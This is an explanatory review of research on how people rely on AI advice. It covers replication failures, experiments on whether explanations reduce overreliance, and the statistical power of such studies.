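### Thinking about God

The clearest failure to replicate in this field concerns a finding that had seemed better supported than most. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. People who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations about food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures. The proposed explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible and makes them rely less on human recommenders. The article also included data from 21 countries (n = 53,563) on the use of robo-advisers (automated investment services).

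The experiments measured willingness to accept recommendations, often in matters of taste, where no recommendation is wrong, so they are evidence about deference, not overreliance. Cutright already suggested in Duke University's press release, *Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), that subtle reminders of God or other awe-inspiring cues could make consumers more open to AI recommendations.

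Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that had run online and kept closely to the original procedures. Their team included an author of *Algorithm appreciation* and an author of *Algorithm Aversion*. They found no effect significantly different from zero in any of the five. An online atlas of replications run by FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, quotes these correlations:

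- Study 1: 0.03
- Study 2a: 0.02
- Study 2b: 0.03
- Study 3: 0.00

For an evenly split yes-or-no choice, these correlations correspond to gaps of three percentage points or less. The original experiments averaged 308 people, and a simple comparison of two groups with that many people in total needs a correlation of about 0.11 to be significant. A single replication of that size could not rule out 0.11, since an estimate of 0.03 from 300 people has an interval of -0.08 to 0.14. The four replications together can rule it out, because even if each had only 300 people, their average would be 0.02 with an interval of roughly -0.04 to 0.08. The replications count against effects as large as the original experiments could readily detect, though a very small effect could still exist.

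In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that the strength of the effect may depend on whether participants did what was supposed to bring God to mind and on how they felt about AI beforehand.

Poor adherence would dilute an effect. If the reminder works only on people who engage with it, and half the participants don't, the average effect is halved. But poor adherence could shrink a correlation of 0.11 to 0.02 only if fewer than one person in five engaged, assuming that everyone did in the original experiments. The estimates are uncertain enough to allow a less extreme figure, but adherence would still have to be much worse than before.

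Researchers also cannot settle the matter by analysing only the people who complied. Those who engage seriously with a task about God may be more religious or more conscientious than those who don't, and the control group has no equivalent subset. Researchers would do better to use a task that is hard to skip and to preregister how they will measure adherence in both groups.

Splitting the sample by baseline attitudes is fairer, provided that researchers measure those attitudes before the manipulation. Baseline attitudes could plausibly matter, because if most participants already favour AI recommendations, a reminder of God has little room to make them more favourable. But an explanation proposed after a failed replication is exploratory until a new experiment confirms it. Even if one did, the effect would be narrower than the 2023 article claimed, since the article presented it as general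 across a wide variety of contexts.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the other three experiments and can't say why the published effects failed to appear. They add that any moderator must be hard to detect, because they followed the original procedures so closely.

In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported a related finding, that reminders of God encourage people to take risks. All nine of their studies were statistically significant. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications with 1,104 people, which failed on all four of the criteria described earlier. Nine significant results out of nine should themselves make readers cautious, because even if the effect were real and each study had 80% power, all nine would be significant only 13% of the time.

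### What the dispute shows about preregistration

The researchers preregistered eight times, but this did not guarantee that the finding would replicate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain five significant results in a row in the predicted direction. If the reminder had no effect, each experiment would have had a 1 in 40 chance of such a result, and five in a row would occur about once in 100 million attempts.

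Several explanations for the failed replication remain. The original participants may have differed from the later ones in a relevant way. The plans may have left room for choices that affected the results, or the researchers may have departed from them. Other experiments may have failed and gone unpublished. The published exchange doesn't show which of these happened, and a failed replication is not evidence of misconduct.

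One case also can't show that preregistration is useless. To learn whether it helps, researchers would have to compare how often preregistered and non-preregistered findings replicate, using studies with similar topics and sample sizes. The project by Tyner and colleagues offers little of that comparison because it sampled papers from 2009 to 2018, when preregistration was still uncommon. The God experiments do show that preregistration leaves a useful record, since outsiders could see what the original researchers had set out to test and repeat it.

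### How few attempts are on record

FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is the search page of the same atlas, which pairs more than 4,400 findings from many disciplines with attempts to replicate or reproduce them. It lists one replication of the original God experiments, by Moore and colleagues, and records it as failed. It lists no attempt to repeat Moore and colleagues' own work.

*Algorithm Aversion* has been cited far more often than it has been replicated. According to *Selecting a study for replication*, Google Scholar counted 1,359 citations of the article by February 2023. The same notes mention at least one replication of Study 3b, by Jung and Seiter. Many of the citing papers study ways to reduce algorithm aversion, which presupposes that the effect exists.

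The atlas is incomplete, and its maintainers ask people to submit missing replications. FORRT also warns that a missing record is not evidence that a finding failed to replicate. It may mean that nobody has tried, or that an attempt is missing from the atlas. The label "failed" reduces a set of estimates to one word, so readers should look up the effect sizes and intervals behind it. The invented replication with 100 people would get the same label as the one with 4,000.

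## Do findings on explanations hold up across studies?

Few researchers who develop explanation methods test them on people, so there are few results to repeat. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had evaluated an explanation method with people.

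The true share is probably higher. The search counted a paper only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test" or "feedback". It would have missed the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, whose abstract mentions an "experimental study with 274 participants". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users, so the share depends heavily on which papers a search covers.

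Many of the 128 evaluations provide little evidence about reliance. According to Suh and colleagues, researchers in many of them simply asked people whether an explanation method was explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously worse one. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### A replication on trust

FORRT's replication atlas has a page, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, on a study by Grimmelikhuijsen, who tested whether transparency makes people trust automated government decisions. The page lists one replication, with a "mixed" outcome.

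In *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the original study in China. Explaining the algorithm's decisions again increased trust. Access to the algorithm also affected trust, which it had not done in the original study. Transparency had larger effects for decisions that involve more discretion.

The result about explanations therefore held up, and "mixed" refers mainly to the result about access. The effect of access may differ between the two countries, but chance could also produce this pattern. If the true effect were the same modest size in both, one study could easily find it significant and the other not. Comparing the two estimates directly, with an interval for the difference, would provide better evidence.

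Both studies measured trust, though, rather than reliance. Most of the evidence on overreliance comes from conceptual replications, so when two studies disagree, the reason could be a difference in the task, the explanation or the measure, or it could be chance.

### Do explanations make people accept more wrong advice?

Researchers often trace this claim to Bansal and colleagues (2021), who studied tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well, including judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, report that explanations did not improve performance more than the AI's advice alone did. The explanations appeared to make people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

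Later papers don't always cite this finding the same way. Casolin and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations typically increase overreliance. Elsewhere in their article, Vasconcelos and colleagues make the much weaker claim that explanations did not decrease overreliance.

Casolin and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation. Participants named the species of bird in 12 photographs, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on five of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw which parts of the photograph had most influenced that answer, and a third saw two similar photographs from the AI's training data. A fourth saw the similar photographs with the important parts highlighted.

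| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

When the advice was wrong, people in the two groups that saw similar photographs kept a smaller share of their right first answers than people in the group without explanations. This share, called relative self-reliance, was 12.8 points lower (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6). They may also have been more willing to accept right advice, as their relative AI reliance was 8.6 points higher, with an interval of about -2 to 19 if the groups were equal in size. This pattern suggests greater deference to the AI. Highlighted features alone had no clear effect on either measure.

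The researchers decided to combine the two photograph groups after seeing the data. They used Scheffé's method, which widens the confidence intervals to allow for comparisons chosen this way. This makes the result more credible than most exploratory findings, but the true effect could still be close to zero.

Similar photographs may mislead people because they look like independent evidence. The AI picks photographs that share the features it detected in the original, so if those features led it to the wrong species, the photographs will probably show that species too.

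In a second task, participants guessed what the AI would answer for four new photographs, using only its explanations. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was of high quality, people who saw similar photographs guessed its answer 34 points (13 to 55) more often than people who saw only highlighted features. However, they were no better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting a model and correcting it.

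Results from other experiments are inconsistent. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 7 percentage points. Cecil and colleagues found no clear effect in their hiring experiments. If people accept 40% of wrong recommendations without explanations, the hiring estimates imply that explanations reduce acceptance by about 2 points on average. The two results then differ by about 9 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 15, so chance alone is unlikely to account for the difference.

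The type of explanation may account for the gap. A paragraph of reasons or a similar photograph adds apparent support for the answer, while a heatmap only points to words the person can already read. But the chatbot questions were also much harder than the hiring decisions, and no experiment has yet separated these two possible causes by showing paragraphs and heatmaps for the same items.

Even the same type of explanation can give different results across studies. Casolin and colleagues cite an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, and a study by Chen and colleagues in which participants were more accurate with examples than with highlighted features. Chen's participants saw labels with the examples and thought aloud as they worked, while Casolin's did neither. Either difference could make a misleading example useful, because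 a label can reveal that a similar-looking bird belongs to another species, and thinking aloud may make people look more closely.

### Do explanations help when they are easy to check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a reason why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. People can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the advice, or accept the advice unchecked. Accepting it takes the least effort, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task. For an LSAT question, reading an argument for the answer may take about as much effort as working out the answer, so people have little reason to read it carefully.

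The team tested this theory in five experiments with 731 participants recruited through Prolific. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants each judged 30 easy and medium mazes, with wrong advice on six. The other half each judged 15 hard mazes, with wrong advice on only three. The coefficients appear to be log-odds, so the table converts them to odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means people accepted wrong advice less often when they saw the highlighted route.

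| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No route vs highlighted route, Study 1 | easy | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| No route vs highlighted route, Study 1 | medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| No route vs highlighted route, Study 1 | hard | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| No route vs highlighted route, Study 4 | hard, with bonuses | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
| Route in words vs highlighted route, Study 2 | medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
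| Route in words vs highlighted route, Study 2 | hard | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |

The effect on hard mazes is large. With an odds ratio of 5.7, someone who would accept 40% of the wrong advice without a highlighted route would accept only about 10% with one. In an exploratory analysis, highlighted routes also made people more accurate overall on hard mazes, so the routes did not simply make people reject more advice, right or wrong.

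This is also the best-replicated finding in the article. Study 4 tested the same preregistered hypothesis with 114 new participants, randomly assigned to see the route or not. The effect was at least as large as before, though each person saw only about four wrong recommendations. The finding mainly lacks a replication by another team.

Study 2 gives weaker evidence. It compared highlighted routes with routes written out as directions, such as "left, up, right". The team gave written routes to 170 new participants and compared them with the Study 1 participants who had seen highlighted routes, so assignment to the two groups was not random. If the Study 1 participants happened to be more careful, highlighted routes would look better than they are. Because both studies use the same highlighted-route group, this bias would affect both results, so they are not independent.

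Study 3 reused participants from both earlier studies and added 31 people, who saw explanations designed to make errors obvious. Fifteen of them saw the rest of the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted any wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that there may be no minimum level of overreliance. But with 15 people, the result is consistent with up to about a fifth of people accepting wrong advice at least once. The team acknowledged that the study was exploratory.

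The other two experiments tested whether people respond to incentives. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze lowered the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3). In Study 5, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They valued highlighted routes at 18.6 credits out of 100 (9.5 to 27.8), or about 2 cents, more than written ones. This result supports the idea that easy explanations save effort, but it doesn't measure whether people catch errors.

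#### Does the effect depend on difficulty?

The theory predicts that explanations help more when the task is harder. The estimates increase with difficulty, but the evidence is less clear than this pattern suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the result for easy mazes as confirming their prediction of no effect, but the interval is also compatible with explanations multiplying the odds of accepting wrong advice by five or dividing them by almost nine.

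The odds ratio for the effect of routes is about five times as large on hard mazes as on easy ones, but the interval for that comparison runs from roughly 0.6 to 41. The experiment shows that routes help on hard mazes, but not that they help more there than on easy ones.

The easy mazes left little room for explanations to reduce acceptance of wrong advice. The team kept an easy maze only if all six people in a pre-test solved it without help. Without explanations, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 50 times higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. If people accepted 30% of wrong advice on medium mazes, for example, they would accept less than 1% on easy ones.

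The choice of task is another problem. The team had earlier preregistered two experiments with similar hypotheses, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The effect did not seem large, so they stopped both well short of the planned sample and did not report the values. They disclosed this in an appendix and suggested that even the hard passages, which had five paragraphs, were too easy to skim.

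That account is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. But the team found support for the theory only after switching to a task that suited it better. A route through a maze is also an unusually good explanation because it contains everything someone needs to check the answer, whereas highlighted words in a review or a medical record don't prove a conclusion right or wrong.

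### Why did another study find the opposite pattern?

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. All saw the AI's answer with each biography, and 97 also saw highlighted words that counted for or against that answer.

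Each participant judged 19 biographies with AI advice, five of them with wrong advice. The researchers had picked 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong and most of the 12 volunteers in a pre-study disagreed with it. Participants judged the nine that they didn't see with advice on their own first, which gave the researchers a measure of difficulty from the same population. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer without advice,

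difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly across the five professions. It is 0.5 when 60% choose the most popular answer. The 14 biographies ranged in difficulty from 0.1 to 0.66.

The fitted model implies that at a difficulty of 0.1, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.4 times higher without explanations than with them. The difference disappeared at a difficulty of around 0.5. For the hardest biography, the odds were about 1.4 times higher with explanations, though the data don't clearly show that explanations did harm there.

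Much of the conflict with the maze experiments comes from different meanings of "hard". A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn route makes that answer quick to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it is hard because several professions seem plausible, and highlighting a few words doesn't settle which is right. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction too, and compare their hard cases to medical images with an unclear diagnosis.

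The measures also differ on easy tasks. The AI's wrong answers persuaded some people even on easy biographies, so there was some overreliance for explanations to reduce, but there was almost none on easy mazes.

Both results fit the more specific claim that an explanation helps when it lets people recognise the right answer with little effort. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin that also fits this claim. In that study, explanations of how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction improved appropriate reliance on a task participants knew something about, but not on one they knew little about.

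However, the effect of difficulty in the biography study is fragile:

- The interaction between explanations and difficulty was only just significant for agreement with wrong advice (p = .039), and it was not significant for accuracy on the same trials (p = .118).
- When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared each group's agreement with its level without AI, explanations made no significant difference at any level.
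- They had expected explanations to have no effect on easy decisions, so the main finding was not a prediction that came true.
- Difficulty varied across only 14 biographies, each with its own highlighted words. If the highlighting happened to be clearer on two or three easy ones, that could look like an effect of difficulty.

Adding items would help more than adding participants. A new experiment could also vary both kinds of difficulty at once, for example by using long and short contracts that contain either a clear or an ambiguous breach. If checking is what matters, highlighting the relevant clause should help most with a clear breach in a long contract.

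### Does it help to make people think first?

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. For example, people had to wait before they saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, or had to ask for them. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these measures reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. People did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

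The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right 75% of the time on a two-choice task, and a waiting period lowers overreliance by 12 points. This adds 0.25 × 12 = 3 points to accuracy. If the waiting period also raises underreliance by 4 points, that subtracts 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, which cancels the gain. With more than two choices, the net effect is worse, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer.

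Later results are fairly consistent with the original ones. Kokje et al. found the same trade-off in their face-matching experiments. Their tasks were very different from the original ones, so the drop in deference doesn't seem to depend on one set of materials. But the results have not supported the hope that people who think first will mainly reject the wrong advice.

### Does it help to show evidence without a recommendation?

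In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a more radical change called Evaluative AI. The system shows evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide, instead of recommending an answer. Two experiments that tested this idea led to different conclusions.

Le and colleagues tested showing people evidence for and against each option in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). Participants from Prolific used a house's features to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. People who saw this evidence made better decisions than people who received recommendations or explanations alone, and they took no longer.

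Kornowicz (2024) did not find this benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In his preregistered experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored their estimates with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.8² = 0.64 if the person earns less. Always saying 50% gives 0.25.

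| Group | People | Average Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz predicted that the Evaluative AI group would make the best decisions, but on average its decisions were the worst. The differences among the five groups were not significant (p = .154 after correction for multiple tests).

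We could normally learn little from a non-significant result in this experiment. The model's Brier score was 0.178, so people in the no-AI group would have improved by only about 0.022 on average by copying it. A simple comparison between two groups of about 75 would need a difference of about 0.05 to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The experiment was therefore too small to reliably detect even the full benefit of copying the model.

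The Evaluative AI group scored 0.030 worse than the group without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.008 better to 0.068 worse, so any benefit on this task is probably small. It scored 0.057 worse than the recommendation-only group (0.021 to 0.093). But that is the largest of the ten pairwise differences between groups, and Kornowicz did not plan to test it separately, so it should be tested in a new experiment.

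A more conventional test of explanations, using the same data, also showed no sign of a benefit. Adding evidence to a recommendation made the average score 0.028 worse, with an interval from 0.005 better to 0.061 worse, and people took 16 seconds longer per decision.

#### What could explain the disagreement?

The measure is an unlikely cause, since both experiments used the Brier score. The tasks and the displays differed in several ways:

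| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | house price: low, medium or high | income above or below the median |
| Features shown | 6 | 20 |
| Decisions per person | 12 | 4 |
| Evidence | bar charts, some shown by default | bar charts and text, shown only on request |
| Group without AI | no | yes |

How people got the evidence could matter a great deal. Only 57 of the 91 people in Kornowicz's Evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides in every round. The others sometimes decided without some or all of the AI's help. This would explain a smaller benefit, but not why the group did worse on average than people who had no AI.

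Practice may also explain the difference. People may learn how to weigh the evidence over 12 decisions, but they have little chance to do so over four. Kornowicz chose four to offer a larger bonus for each and make the stakes feel higher. Using fewer decisions also made each person's score noisier.

The conclusion also depends on the comparison group. Le and colleagues compared Evaluative AI with other forms of AI help, so their result doesn't show how people would have done alone. Chance is also a serious possible explanation, because each claim is based on one experiment. A useful next study would run both tasks with the same participants and randomly assign whether the evidence appears by default.

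### What can an average hide?

Researchers often combine conflicting studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones. This works well when the studies estimate roughly the same effect, but experiments on explanations often estimate different effects.

The three hiring experiments by Cecil and colleagues and the two experiments that tested highlighted routes on hard mazes all estimate how much explanations increase the odds of rejecting wrong advice. A common-effect model, which assumes that explanations work equally well in every study, gives a combined odds ratio of 1.3 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.6). A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, gives 2.1 (1.0 to 4.1).

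Neither average describes the results for either task. The hiring experiments average 1.08, and the two maze estimates are 5.7 and 11.8. By the standard I² calculation, about 91% of the variation between the five estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The hiring experiments count most in the first average because their estimates are more precise. Adding more maze experiments would raise that average but wouldn't help an employer decide whether to use heatmaps for résumés.

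An average also leaves out unreported studies. The two Wikipedia experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped early tested a closely related claim, apparently with small effects, but no meta-analysis can include them without their numerical results. Tests for publication bias are designed to detect signs of missing studies, such as small studies with unusually large effects. They would have little chance of detecting any with five estimates. With tasks this varied, such a pattern could also arise because the smaller studies used better explanations.

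#### Opposite effects on right and wrong advice

A meta-analysis of final accuracy can also miss effects of explanations on reliance, because reliance can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. In Casolin and colleagues' study, people who saw similar photographs as an explanation accepted right advice after a wrong first answer about 8 points more often than people who saw no explanation. They also gave up a right first answer after wrong advice about 9 points more often. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 7.3 and 7.2 points.

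For a two-choice task, the effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. If the AI is right on a share *p* of trials, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by *a* points and acceptance of wrong advice by *b* points, then

change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, *a* was about 9, *b* was about 7 and the AI was right half the time, so accuracy rose by only about 1 point. Suppose people reacted to the explanations in the same way when the AI was more or less accurate:

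| AI accuracy | Change in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| 30% | -2.2 points |
| 50% | +1.0 point |
| 80% | +5.8 points |

The same explanation would look harmful, useless or helpful depending on how often the researchers had the AI give wrong advice. A pooled effect on people's accuracy therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI was in each study. An average near zero could mean that explanations don't affect people, or that they make people defer more to the AI but the benefits and harms happen to cancel out in these studies.

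Meta-analysts can avoid this by pooling the effects on right and wrong advice separately, but they need studies that report both. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that many don't, so someone would have to calculate the missing measure from the trial-level data, if the researchers have shared them.

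## How precisely can a small online sample estimate deference?

In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants judged 30 mazes and received wrong advice on six. If 100 people did this task, they would make 3,000 decisions, but researchers could use only the 600 made with wrong advice to measure overreliance. The other 2,400 would show how often people reject correct advice. An experiment can therefore collect many decisions and still estimate overreliance imprecisely.

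### How much do people's scores vary?

Overreliance scores differ partly because some people accept wrong advice more readily than others. They also differ by chance, because six trials measure a person only roughly. Someone who accepts wrong advice half the time in the long run will accept it in exactly three of six trials only about 31% of the time.

Let *p* be the average long-run rate of accepting wrong advice, *s* the standard deviation of that rate between people, and *m* the number of wrong-advice trials each person sees. For a person whose own long-run rate is *r*, chance adds a variance of *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*. Averaged over everyone, *r*(1 − *r*) equals *p*(1 − *p*) − *s*², because the average of *r*² is *p*² + *s*². The two sources of variation add up:

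variance of one person's score = *s*² + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *s*²) / *m*

If average overreliance is 50%, the standard deviation between people is 20 points and each person sees six wrong recommendations, the variance is

0.04 + (0.25 − 0.04) / 6 = 0.075

The scores have a variance of 0.075, so their standard deviation is √0.075, or about 27 points. The difference between two groups of 50 people then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.075 / 50) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, or ±10.7 points. If the researchers observed a 5-point fall in overreliance, the data would be consistent with effects ranging from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 6.

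The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. It is 2.8 standard errors, made up of the 1.96 needed for significance and another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates clear that bar. With 50 people per group, it is about 15 points. To detect a 5-point effect, each group needs

2 × 2.8² × 0.075 / 0.05² ≈ 470 people

The table shows how these figures change with the number of wrong-advice trials.

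| Wrong-advice trials per person | Variance of a score | 95% interval, 50 per group | Minimum detectable effect, 50 per group | People per group to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | ±19.6 points | 28 points | 1,570 |
| 3 | 0.110 | ±13.0 points | 19 points | 690 |
| 6 | 0.075 | ±10.7 points | 15 points | 470 |
| 12 | 0.058 | ±9.4 points | 13 points | 361 |
| 24 | 0.049 | ±8.7 points | 12 points | 306 |
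| no limit | 0.040 | ±7.8 points | 11 points | 251 |

Adding trials helps most when each person has only a few. The researchers still need about 250 people per group however many trials they add, because people differ in how much they defer.

Longer tasks are also expensive. If the AI is right 80% of the time, participants need 30 trials to see six wrong recommendations and 120 trials to see 24. The 120-trial task needs a third fewer people but about 2.6 times as many decisions in total. Researchers who pay online participants by the minute would usually do better to recruit more people. A long task makes more sense with doctors or judges, who are hard to recruit.

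These figures depend on the standard deviation between people, which researchers rarely know in advance. If it were 30 points, they would need about 730 people per group with six trials each, and still about 610 with 24. If it were 10 points, they would need about 310 people per group with six trials and only 126 with 24. Participants who copy every recommendation without reading increase this standard deviation. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot by rearranging the variance formula, though a small pilot gives only a rough value.

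A same-person design avoids much of this problem. Each participant gets explanations on half the trials, so differences between people largely cancel out. Suppose 100 people each see three wrong recommendations with an explanation and three without. If explanations affect everyone equally, the interval is ±7.3 points, compared with ±10.7 for two groups of 50. However, explanations on some trials may change how people respond on the others.

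### Trials are not people

Fifty people with six wrong-advice trials each produce 300 decisions. Researchers who analyse these as if they came from 300 different people will get intervals that are too narrow, because a person who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. The calculated standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 5.5, and the false positive rate would be about 14% instead of the intended 5%. The error gets worse with more trials per person, and with 24 trials each the false positive rate would be about 36%.

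Researchers can avoid it by calculating one score per person and comparing the scores, or by fitting a mixed-effects model.

### What does significance do to small studies?

In the hiring experiments, explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about 2 points on average, so a true effect of 5 points would be fairly large by comparison. But a study with 50 people per group would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it.

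The 15% of studies that found a significant effect would exaggerate its size, because an estimate must be at least 10.7 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true effect. Significant estimates in the right direction would average 13.6 points. If the true effect were 2 points, about 15% of the significant results would be in the wrong direction.

Published effects can be exaggerated without any dishonesty if researchers or journals favour significant results. Replication Index, a blog about replication, points out that the studies least able to estimate an effect accurately are also the most likely to exaggerate it when their results are significant. In a small study, only a large estimated effect can reach significance, so a large significant effect is less impressive than it may look.

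*Raising the Stakes* (2025) recruited 60 people through Prolific and analysed data from 52 of them, 24 under low stakes and 28 under raised stakes. People under raised stakes overrelied more on the AI, with an effect size of *r* = 0.27, although the researchers had expected them to do better. The groups did not differ significantly on any other performance measure.

With 52 people, the smallest *r* that the study could have reported as significant is about 0.27, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.51. If scores varied as much as in the worked example, this *r* would correspond to a difference of about 15 points. The true effect may well be much smaller. If it were half as large, a replication would need about 430 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

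### Cases are a sample too

An employer wants to know whether explanations help with résumés in general, not just the few the researchers chose. Explanations may expose the AI's mistake on one résumé and hide its mistake on another, so the average effect depends on which résumés are in the experiment.

Suppose the effect of explanations varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six wrong-advice cases, the choice of cases alone gives a standard error of 10/√6 = 4.1 points, or an interval of ±8 points. Recruiting more people does not reduce this uncertainty. When the uncertainty from sampling participants is included, the interval is about ±13 points with 50 people per group and nearly ±9 with 470.

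Differences in difficulty between cases matter less, because both groups see the same ones. A hard résumé raises overreliance in both groups, so its effect mostly cancels out when researchers compare them.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants chose between advice from an AI and advice from a human expert on dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. One group chose without seeing the advice, while another first read both pieces with their sources. Reading the advice raised the share of choices that favoured the AI from 27.4% to 46.8%. But on four of the 20 dilemmas, it lowered that share by more than sampling error could explain, so a study that used only those four would have reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others and that the AI's advice on them was more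 abstract.

When researchers study the explanations themselves, the number of explanations can limit what they are able to detect. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic quality scores match people's ratings of explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. The researchers collected 2,004 sets of ratings from 167 participants, but for only 25 or 30 explanations from each of three datasets. Their power analysis found an 80% chance of detecting correlations of 0.5 or more within a dataset. They would have needed more explanations to detect smaller correlations, because adding participants would only have made each explanation's average rating more reliable.

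The easiest remedy is to prepare a large pool of cases and show each person a random selection. If the pool has 60 wrong-advice cases and each person still sees only six, the uncertainty from the choice of cases falls from ±8 to about ±2.5 points. Similarly, each participant in the ethics experiment saw five of its 20 dilemmas. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians reviewed four randomly chosen patient cases and could then review the remaining two. That spreads clinicians across the cases, but there were only six cases in total.

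With only a random intercept for each case, a statistical model accounts for some cases being harder than others but holds the effect of explanations constant across them. Researchers also need a random slope, which lets that effect vary by case, if they want the interval to apply to new cases. The ethics experiment's planned model had only random intercepts, so its intervals probably understate the uncertainty about other dilemmas.

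### What happens when people learn during the task?

The calculations so far assume that people respond to advice on the last trial as they did on the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows what can go wrong when this assumption fails. It defines four estimands, the exact quantities an experiment is designed to estimate. The invented figures below show how often people are right on the 20th trial, depending on whether they had advice on earlier trials.

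| Advice on trials 1 to 19 | Advice on trial 20 | Right answers on trial 20 |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% |
| no | yes | 70% |
| yes | yes | 66% |
| yes | no | 55% |

- The immediate effect is what advice does for someone who has never had it before: 70 − 60 = +10 points.
- The habituation effect is what earlier advice does to someone who has advice now: 66 − 70 = −4 points.
- The global effect compares always having advice with never having it: 66 − 60 = +6 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
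- The skilling effect is what earlier advice does to someone who has now lost it: 55 − 60 = −5 points. A negative value suggests that people have become worse at the task on their own.

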